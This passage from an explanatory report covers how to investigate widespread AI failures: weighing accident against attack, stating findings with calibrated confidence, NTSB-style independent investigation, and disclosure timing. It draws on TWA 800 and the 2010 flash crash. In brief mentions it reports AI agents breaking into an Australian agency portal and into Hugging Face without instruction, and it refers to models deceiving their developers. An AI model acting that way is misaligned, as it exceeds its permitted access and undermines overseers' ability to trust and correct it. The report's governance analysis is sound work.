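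They scored an epidemic of tularemia, a bacterial disease that people usually catch from infected animals, in Kosovo from October 1999 to May 2000. The war there had just ended, and local representatives and relief organisations had asked whether somebody might have released the bacteria on purpose. The procedure indicated that this was "doubtful". *Tularemia Outbreak Investigation in Kosovo* (Reintjes, Dedushaj and colleagues, 2002) lists Grunow as an author, which shows that Grunow also helped investigate the outbreak on the ground. Kosovo is therefore a useful illustration of the procedure but not an independent test of it.

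Adding points can give the same answer as Bayes' rule if each clue's points are the logarithm of its likelihood ratio and the total starts from the logarithm of the base-rate odds. The first calculation for the hospital group would be −1.28 − 1.00 + 0.90 + 0.48 = −0.90, and 10 to the power of −0.90 is 0.126, the same odds as before. Grunow and Finke's points represent how important they thought each criterion was, so nobody can convert a total directly into a probability.

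Chen, Chughtai and MacIntyre (2019), in *Recalibration of the Grunow–Finke Assessment Tool to Improve Performance*, call the tool the most widely used of its kind but say it has low sensitivity, meaning it misses too many attacks. They adjusted it using 11 historical outbreaks, eight of them confirmed as unnatural. The sample is so small that getting one more of the eight right raises the measured sensitivity by 12.5 percentage points.

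Individual criteria can also mislead, including the rarity of a germ as a sign of attack. *Natural outbreaks and bioterrorism* notes that the Rajneesh sect used a common salmonella bacterium in its attacks, while Ebola, which is on official lists of the most dangerous agents, has caused large natural outbreaks. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* warns against treating genetic evidence alone as proof of either a laboratory accident or an attack.

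The most serious problem with adapting the tool to AI is that it has only two outcomes, natural and deliberate. *Analysis of COVID-19 outbreak origin in China in 2019* criticises earlier methods for having no scenario for an accident. The Sverdlovsk outbreak was an accident, and most AI failures probably are too. An AI version would need a separate score for each of the five explanations.

Few health agencies use such tools routinely. Agencies assume by default that epidemics are natural, according to *Converging and emerging threats to health security*. Given the base rates, that assumption will usually be right, but an agency that never checks it will miss the rare attack.

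### How sure is sure enough to act?

The certainty an operator needs depends on what it plans to do. Acting makes sense if the probability of an attack is higher than

harm if wrong / (harm if wrong + benefit if right)

The figures in this table are invented and show only how widely the threshold can vary.

| Action | Harm if there was no attack | Benefit if there was | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
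| Replace administrator passwords | 1 | 49 | 2% |
| Warn other companies privately | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| Disconnect the suspect machines | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Publicly accuse somebody | 9 | 1 | 90% |

With these figures, the hospital group should replace its passwords even if the chance of an attack is only 4%. At 11%, it should also warn other companies and disconnect the machines. Even 68% isn't enough for an accusation, which also requires knowing who was responsible. If there is a 68% chance that the failure was an attack, and an 80% chance that a particular suspect was behind it if it was, the chance that the suspect is guilty is 0.68 × 0.8, or about 54%.

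Baliga and colleagues use the same reasoning for a state deciding whether to retaliate. They set the harm of hitting an innocent party at 1 and measure the benefit of retaliating on the same scale. The state should retaliate only if the benefit is greater than the probability that the suspect is innocent. If the benefit is 0.25, for example, the state has to be more than 75% sure of the culprit. In a version with several weapons, a state that is less sure prefers a less destructive response, because it does less damage if the state is mistaken.

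The model also shows why a victim shouldn't automatically blame the usual suspects. When one attacker becomes more active, the victim suspects it more and the others less, so the others have less to fear and attack more often. Wolitzky told MIT News that if the United States always retaliated against Russia and China first, North Korea and Iran could attack with impunity.

Waiting for perfect proof can also lead to more attacks. In one example, the United States sees an apparent attack from North Korean servers that may be a false alarm. It is willing to retaliate if an attack is at least 50% likely, and North Korea attacks 25% of the time when it has the chance. American analysts then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, but they can find it in only a quarter of its attacks. When they don't find it, they think a false alarm is more likely than they would have before, so the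 United States is less willing to retaliate. North Korea knows this, and its attack rate rises to 33%.

This result depends on the attacker knowing what the defender can detect, and attackers will often know only part of that. The model also assumes that attackers weigh the risk of retaliation, so it applies poorly to an AI system that acts without anyone's instruction. In that case no person decided to attack, so the threat of retaliation could not have deterred anyone from attacking, though it might make the system's operator more careful.

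*A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) advises governments to retaliate hard when the origin of an attack is clear and hold back when it isn't. Protective steps such as new passwords need much less certainty than retaliation does, and an operator that delays them until it has identified the attacker may give the intruder more time.

### Wording the finding

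Two descriptions of the Kosovo result show how word choice can make a finding unclear. Grunow and Finke's abstract calls a deliberate release "doubtful", while Germany's *A Procedure for Differentiating Between the Intentional Release of Biological Warfare Agents* (2004), which summarises the same study for a meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention, calls it "unlikely". "Doubtful" could mean either that the scientists couldn't tell or that a deliberate release probably didn't happen.

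Investigators can avoid this by publishing a scale and giving the number along with the word. The bands below follow those US intelligence agencies use.

| Probability | Wording | The hospital group's case |
|---|---|---|
| 95–99% | Almost certain | |
| 80–95% | Very likely | |
| 55–80% | Likely | 68%, once the change and the log-in prove to be connected |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | |
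| 5–20% | Very unlikely | 11%, with three separate clues |
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | 4%, without the second system |

The probability alone doesn't show how much evidence there is. The homeland security secretary's "98% confident" about the November 2026 outages, for instance, is about what anyone would get from a 6% base rate for attacks and one clue that counted 3 to 1 against. A finding should therefore state separately how well supported the estimate is:

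- High confidence means that several independent records agree and no single new one is likely to change the result.
- Moderate confidence means that the records are good but have gaps, or that the result depends on an assumption nobody has tested.
- Low confidence means that the result depends mostly on one record, or on information from a party with an interest in the outcome.

The hospital group's investigators might write: "An attack is likely (about 68%). We have low confidence in this estimate because it depends mainly on one log-in. We would change it if an employee confirmed using a new laptop that afternoon." If they report "no evidence of an attack", they should also name the logs they searched, the period those logs covered and the share of mock attacks the logs had recorded.

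"Undetermined" is the right finding when the evidence isn't enough to rank two or more of the explanations. It doesn't mean that all five are equally likely, and officials shouldn't treat it as a polite word for "accident". The finding should list what the investigators ruled out, what remains and which record would settle the question. For example, it might read, "The cause is undetermined. Power and network records rule out a natural cause. A mistaken settings change and a deliberate one both remain possible, and we can't tell them apart because a restart erased the server's access log."

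## Decide who investigates and what the public is told

People have little reason to trust a finding if the investigators had a stake in the result or couldn't get the evidence. After an AI failure, the company whose system failed usually holds most of the evidence and has the most to lose. Aviation reduced this conflict of interest long ago by having one body look for causes and another handle questions of guilt.

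### Why air-crash investigators don't assign blame

Most countries investigate air crashes under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, which makes preventing further accidents the only purpose of an investigation and requires any legal proceedings over blame to be separate. A mechanic who forgot to tighten a bolt is more likely to admit it to someone who can't punish anybody. Annex 13 therefore restricts the release of witness statements and cockpit recordings, and US law keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages.

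The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, operated, designed or built the aircraft can send representatives. In the United States, the airline and the manufacturer supply experts who help establish the facts, but the NTSB excludes them from its decision about the cause. The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* applies the same limit to other government agencies.

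If the investigators suspect a crime, Annex 13 requires them to alert the security authorities immediately. US law adds two rules:

- If a federal law-enforcement agency suspects an intentional criminal act and notifies the NTSB, the NTSB must consult it and take steps to preserve the evidence.
- If the Attorney General, after consulting the NTSB's chairman, determines that circumstances reasonably indicate that such an act may have caused the accident, the NTSB must hand the lead to the FBI. The NTSB can still continue its own investigation.

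Suspicion alone is enough to justify protecting the evidence, but a named official must decide whether to change the lead agency. Congress added both rules in November 2000. A year earlier, the NTSB was preparing to hand the EgyptAir 990 investigation to the FBI, but the NTSB kept the lead after Egypt objected. The need for clearer rules had been obvious since an earlier crash, which the two agencies investigated side by side for 16 months.

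### TWA flight 800

On 17 July 1996, a TWA Boeing 747 exploded off Long Island, New York, 12 minutes after leaving for Paris. All 230 people on board died. The NTSB had priority by law, but the FBI opened a criminal investigation at once and controlled much of the evidence.

There were good reasons to suspect an attack. The pilots had sent no distress call, a bomb had destroyed another 747 over Lockerbie in 1988, and many witnesses had seen a streak of light in the sky. In August, laboratories found traces of the explosives RDX and PETN on wreckage. A *New York Times* headline then reported "prime evidence" that a device had exploded in the cabin.

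The traces were weaker evidence than they seemed, because explosives can get onto an aircraft in other ways. This one had carried troops during the 1991 Gulf War, and police had reportedly used it to train a bomb-detection dog about five weeks before the crash. But tests showed that such traces wash off within about two days in seawater, and most of the wreckage had been underwater for longer. The NTSB thought military ships, vehicles or clothing might well have contaminated the wreckage during or after its recovery, but it never established the source.

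The rest of the evidence was strongly against a bomb or missile. Salvage crews recovered more than 95% of the aircraft, and investigators found none of the pitting, cratering or hot-gas damage that a high explosive leaves in nearby metal. No missing area of the aircraft was large enough to have contained all the damage a missile would have done. Of 736 witnesses, 258 had described a streak of light, but the NTSB concluded that most of them had probably seen the burning aircraft after the first explosion.

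The damage instead pointed to the centre fuel tank, which was nearly empty. Air-conditioning units under the tank had heated the remaining fuel, and measurements on a test flight showed that this could produce an explosive vapour. In August 2000 the NTSB concluded that the vapour had exploded. It could not determine for certain what had ignited the vapour, but thought the most likely trigger was a short circuit that sent too much voltage into the tank through the fuel-gauge wiring. Regulators could still act without knowing the ignition source, and in 2008 they required airlines to make the vapour in such tanks less flammable.

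### What the two agencies did to the evidence

One important benefit of the FBI's involvement was that its search made the NTSB's finding much harder to doubt. The FBI's bomb specialists looked for signs of an attack in an almost complete aircraft, so their failure to find any was strong evidence against one. The FBI reported no evidence of a crime when it suspended its investigation in November 1997.

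In the first days, federal prosecutors objected to NTSB staff interviewing witnesses. FBI agents wrote summaries of their interviews instead of word-for-word records and didn't ask the witnesses to check them. The NTSB got access to the summaries in November 1996, with the names removed, and to the names only in April 1998. By then it thought memories had faded too much for new interviews to be worthwhile, so its analysis of the streak of light relied on summaries that nobody could check.

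At a Senate hearing in 1999, Henry Hughes of the NTSB described an FBI agent using a hammer to flatten a piece of wreckage. Flattening it could have destroyed the shape of the damage, which both agencies needed.

Investigators of AI failures can avoid some of this because logs are easy to copy. A safety team and the police can each work from an identical, hashed copy. They still have to agree on the order of tests for unique evidence, such as a damaged control computer. They can interview bystanders together and record every word. Engineers who might be suspects need a separate interview with each team, since they will say less to a safety investigator if a police officer is in the room.

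### Who can investigate an AI failure now

No country in this table has a general accident investigator for AI with the NTSB's independence and powers.

| Place | Who could investigate | Power to obtain logs | Role of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The FBI for crimes, the NTSB for transport accidents, and regulators within their own fields | Warrants and subpoenas, if the failure falls under an agency's powers | Usually runs its own inquiry and chooses which outsiders see the evidence |
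| European Union | National market surveillance authorities for high-risk systems; the AI Office for general-purpose models | Documents and datasets, and source code under strict conditions; the AI Office can demand information and test models | Investigates first and reports to the authority |
| United Kingdom | Police, the data-protection regulator and sector regulators | Varies by regulator; the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement and can't generally compel companies | Usually runs its own inquiry |
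| China | The Cyberspace Administration, the police and the authority for the sector | Broad; network operators must keep logs for at least six months and assist the police | Must report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, and within one hour for critical infrastructure |

The NTSB could investigate a stoppage like Wuhan's if it counted as a transport accident that was catastrophic or part of a recurring problem, but the agency would have no role if AI assistants in hospitals failed. Similarly, the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles without establishing blame, but the UK has no equivalent for other kinds of AI.

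China's authorities can probably obtain a company's records fastest, but their investigations often look for people to punish as well as for causes. Under rules issued in 2007, teams that investigate industrial accidents also decide who was responsible and recommend penalties, which gives the engineers involved a reason to keep quiet. Strong powers to investigate also don't guarantee that the findings will be published, as the missing findings from Wuhan show.

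Investigators may not hear of an event if reporting laws don't cover it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the laws' definitions. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But loss of control of a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. The intrusion into Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably have qualified, if at all, under a separate clause on models that deceive their developers. New York has adopted California's definition. The EU's definition covers harm that has happened but not near misses.

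### When several companies or countries hold the evidence

Sidhu and colleagues also point out that the signs of one incident may be spread among cloud providers, partner companies and the businesses that build on a model, so no single organisation sees them all. Suppose an American company's model runs in an Irish data centre and serves a British hospital. The hospital has the staff's complaints, the data centre has the hardware errors, and the model's developer has the version history. The British regulator that hears from the hospital may have no power over the data centre or the developer.

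One company can also hold the most important evidence for thousands of customers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80% of deployments depend on three model providers. If one of them refuses to release its logs, its customers may be unable to explain the failure, even if they can describe it in detail.

A breach in Australia showed how slowly information can cross a border. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a statistics portal used by the country's social services agency, and the company learned of this in August. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company notified the government only on 10 September, by emailing a general inbox (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). The agency would have had trouble identifying the intruder before then because most of the evidence was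 in another country.

The Budapest Convention on cybercrime lets one member country ask another to preserve computer data quickly for a criminal case. China is not a member, and a purely accidental failure doesn't qualify. AI has no counterpart to Annex 13 setting out which country leads an investigation and which may send representatives. Until one exists, companies could name an emergency contact for each government and agree in their contracts to preserve logs whenever a customer or supplier reports a serious failure.

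### Should there be an independent AI investigator?

Several bills in the US Congress would improve reporting without creating an investigator. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would give developers of the largest models 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. They could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the first report would need to contain very little and that the bill grants no power to demand documents. The AI Kill Switch Act would help investigators more directly by requiring companies to preserve model weights and operating data after certain incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*.

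The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senator Mark Warner, would create a voluntary database that distinguishes security incidents from safety incidents. This distinction would be useful once the cause is known, but a company whose systems have just stopped for no apparent reason would have to guess unless the database also had an "undetermined" category.

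Senator Ed Markey's bill of September 2026 goes further. Johnson reports that it would create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations that could subpoena witnesses and employ its own engineers and forensic experts. The president would appoint five members for five-year terms, subject to Senate approval, with at most three from one party. Like the NTSB, the board would not assign legal fault. It would also study near misses. In November, during the run of technology outages, a bipartisan group proposed a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

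Markey mainly argues that companies have little incentive to disclose their own failures. They do let outsiders investigate, but they decide how long the outsiders have and what they can examine. For example, the three researchers who checked OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion had six days.

The United States has tried something similar for computer security. The Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2022, investigated how Chinese hackers broke into email accounts that Microsoft hosted. In September 2023, Microsoft had published a likely explanation of how they obtained a crucial key. It later admitted to the board that the explanation was inaccurate, but didn't correct it publicly until March 2024, after the board asked about it repeatedly. An inquiry run by Microsoft alone might have left the error in place.

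That board also had serious weaknesses. It could not issue subpoenas, so it depended on companies' cooperation, and no law protected its existence. The government dissolved it in January 2025, while it was investigating another Chinese operation. *Congress moves at tech pace* therefore argues that an AI investigator needs a basis in law. But it notes that the Supreme Court has ended protections against the removal of agency officials, so even a board created by Congress might not be fully independent of the president.

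Opponents of new rules think existing laws may be enough. At a House hearing on 2 December, Representative Eric Burlison warned that a regulation that takes two or three years to develop could be outdated by the time it takes effect. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology-policy group, argued that people had designed the tests, issued the passwords and supervised the agents, and that the law could hold those people to a standard of reasonable care. Johnson (2026) points out in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that the main hacking law may not cover many of the recent cases, because it requires intent and nobody had asked the agent to break in.

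Burlison's concern is a good reason not to write detailed technical rules into law. It is a weaker argument against having an investigator, because the power to demand logs goes out of date more slowly than a rule about a particular kind of model. Chilson is probably right that courts can judge whether a company was careless, but a court usually needs someone to establish the facts first, and a lawsuit gives the company a reason to reveal as little as possible.

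A new board would also compete with AI companies for a small number of experts, and its copies of weights and logs would attract thieves. It could reduce the risk of theft by examining the most sensitive material on the companies' premises.

The biggest problem with Markey's proposal is its scope. The board would review hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure. When many systems fail at once, nobody may know for weeks whether an agent was involved. It would be better to base the board's authority on the size of the failure, so that the board could start work before anyone knew the cause.

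Private arrangements could fill part of the gap. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. A framework in Utah asks companies in the state's AI testing programme to pledge to publish their investigation findings, according to StateScoop. Neither would apply to a company that stayed out of the programme and never made a claim.

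### Four stages of public reporting

Annex 13 sets a timetable that AI investigators could adapt.

| Stage | Timing in aviation | What to say about explanations not yet excluded |
|---|---|---|
| First statement | No fixed deadline; usually within hours | Name the broad possibilities and rule out none without a record that contradicts it |
| Preliminary or factual report | 30 days for the preliminary report | Give the sequence of events, list the missing records and say which tests remain |
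| Final report | 12 months if possible, otherwise a progress statement on each anniversary | Give the probability and confidence for each remaining explanation, and include disagreements |
| Reopening | When significant new evidence appears | Say which earlier findings no longer hold |

A first statement after a mass AI failure might read: "Our assistants stopped at 14:10. We don't know why, and we have not ruled out a fault, an attack or an action by an AI system. Hospitals should switch to paper records. We will publish an update at 18:00." The officials who dismissed terrorism within an hour of the 2003 blackout should have been this cautious.

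When AI systems fail, thirty days would often be too long to wait for the next report, because other customers may be running the same model. The operator should publish what the failed systems had in common as soon as it is reasonably sure of it. A factual report can wait until the clocks and logs agree, and it should leave out theories about motive.

Final reports can take years. If the NTSB hasn't finished one within two years, it must explain the delay to Congress and report its progress every 90 days. Annex 13 lets the countries involved comment on a draft and have unresolved objections attached to the final report.

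Reopening an investigation should require new evidence or a demonstrated error, or the investigation would never end. In 2013 a group that included former investigators asked the NTSB to reconsider its findings on the crash of TWA Flight 800, arguing that radar data showed an explosion outside the aircraft. The NTSB reviewed the petition and rejected it in 2014.

### The flash crash and its second explanation

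On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points, about 9%, and recovered most of its losses within minutes. Automated trading spread the fall from one market to another. The official account named an accidental trigger, but prosecutors later charged someone with deliberate manipulation.

The two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a preliminary report after 12 days. They said they had found no evidence of a typing error, hacking or terrorism but couldn't completely rule these out. This was a good interim finding because it distinguished finding no evidence of a cause from ruling that cause out.

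Their final report, published that September, described how a large investor had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts (agreements whose value follows the share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to make up 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price or time, so it sold faster as trading grew heavier. High-speed traders bought some of the contracts and passed them among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The heavy trading therefore looked like strong demand when there was very little. The exchange's automatic five-second pause helped stop the fall.

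The exchange's owner, CME Group, objected that the investor's sales had been legitimate and made up only a small part of the day's trading.

In April 2015, American prosecutors announced charges against Navinder Sarao, who had been trading from his parents' house in west London. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel so that other traders misjudge supply and demand. On the day of the crash, his program had kept sell orders worth $170 million to $200 million in the market for more than two hours, at least a fifth of all the visible sell orders for that contract. A trader who had studied the market's order data had brought the pattern to the regulators. An inquiry that concentrates on completed trades can easily miss spoofing, because it works through orders that never become trades.

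Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and spoofing. His plea established deliberate wrongdoing, but no court had to decide whether it caused the crash. His program had stopped at about 2:40 p.m., a minute or so before the steepest fall began. Prosecutors argued that its orders had already helped to unbalance the market.

Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin later examined the order records and concluded that Sarao's orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash. They found the 2010 explanation, a large sale in an already fragile market, consistent with the data. Other researchers give more weight to the market's fragility than to the sale. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen emphasised a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps prices in different markets in line. Economists also disagree about whether high-speed trading mainly worsened the fall or gave useful warning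 of it.

The timing and the order data suggest that Sarao may have contributed to the crash but is unlikely to have been its main cause. Someone investigating an AI failure could face the same situation if they found evidence of an intruder in the logs of a system that a faulty update had brought down. The intruder might deserve prosecution even if they didn't cause the failure.

### How much to disclose early

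Early disclosure lets other people protect themselves and can bring in evidence. A study cited by Sidhu and colleagues found that people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services. When officials stay silent, rumours often spread. On the day of the flash crash, news reports suggested that a Citigroup trader had typed "billion" instead of "million", but the bank found no evidence of it.

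Some details help attackers more than others. Telling customers to disconnect version 14 from the internet protects them and reveals little to an intruder, but publishing the exact flaw before a fix exists could lead to more victims. Investigators can share technical details privately with exposed companies and publish them after most have installed the fix. They should also not disclose which logs survived if an intruder or a suspected insider could still delete them.

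Fear of panic is usually a poor reason to withhold a warning. People in disasters tend to behave more sensibly than officials expect, especially if the warning tells them what to do. Financial systems are an exception, because customers who hear that a bank's AI has failed may all reasonably try to withdraw their money before others do. In that case, the bank and its regulator should have the facts and a plan for payments ready before they announce the failure, and this may justify a delay of hours but not weeks.

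Protecting a trial mostly means withholding names, private statements and opinions about guilt. Ten days after TWA 800 exploded, a bomb went off at the Atlanta Olympics, and news organisations soon identified the security guard Richard Jewell as a suspect. Jewell had found the bomb and helped move people away. Prosecutors cleared him three months later, but the public accusation had already harmed him.

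Secrecy to protect a trial should also have an end date. American prosecutors kept the charges against Sarao sealed for about two months, until British police could arrest him. A safety investigator could have published a warning about spoofing during that time without mentioning Sarao.
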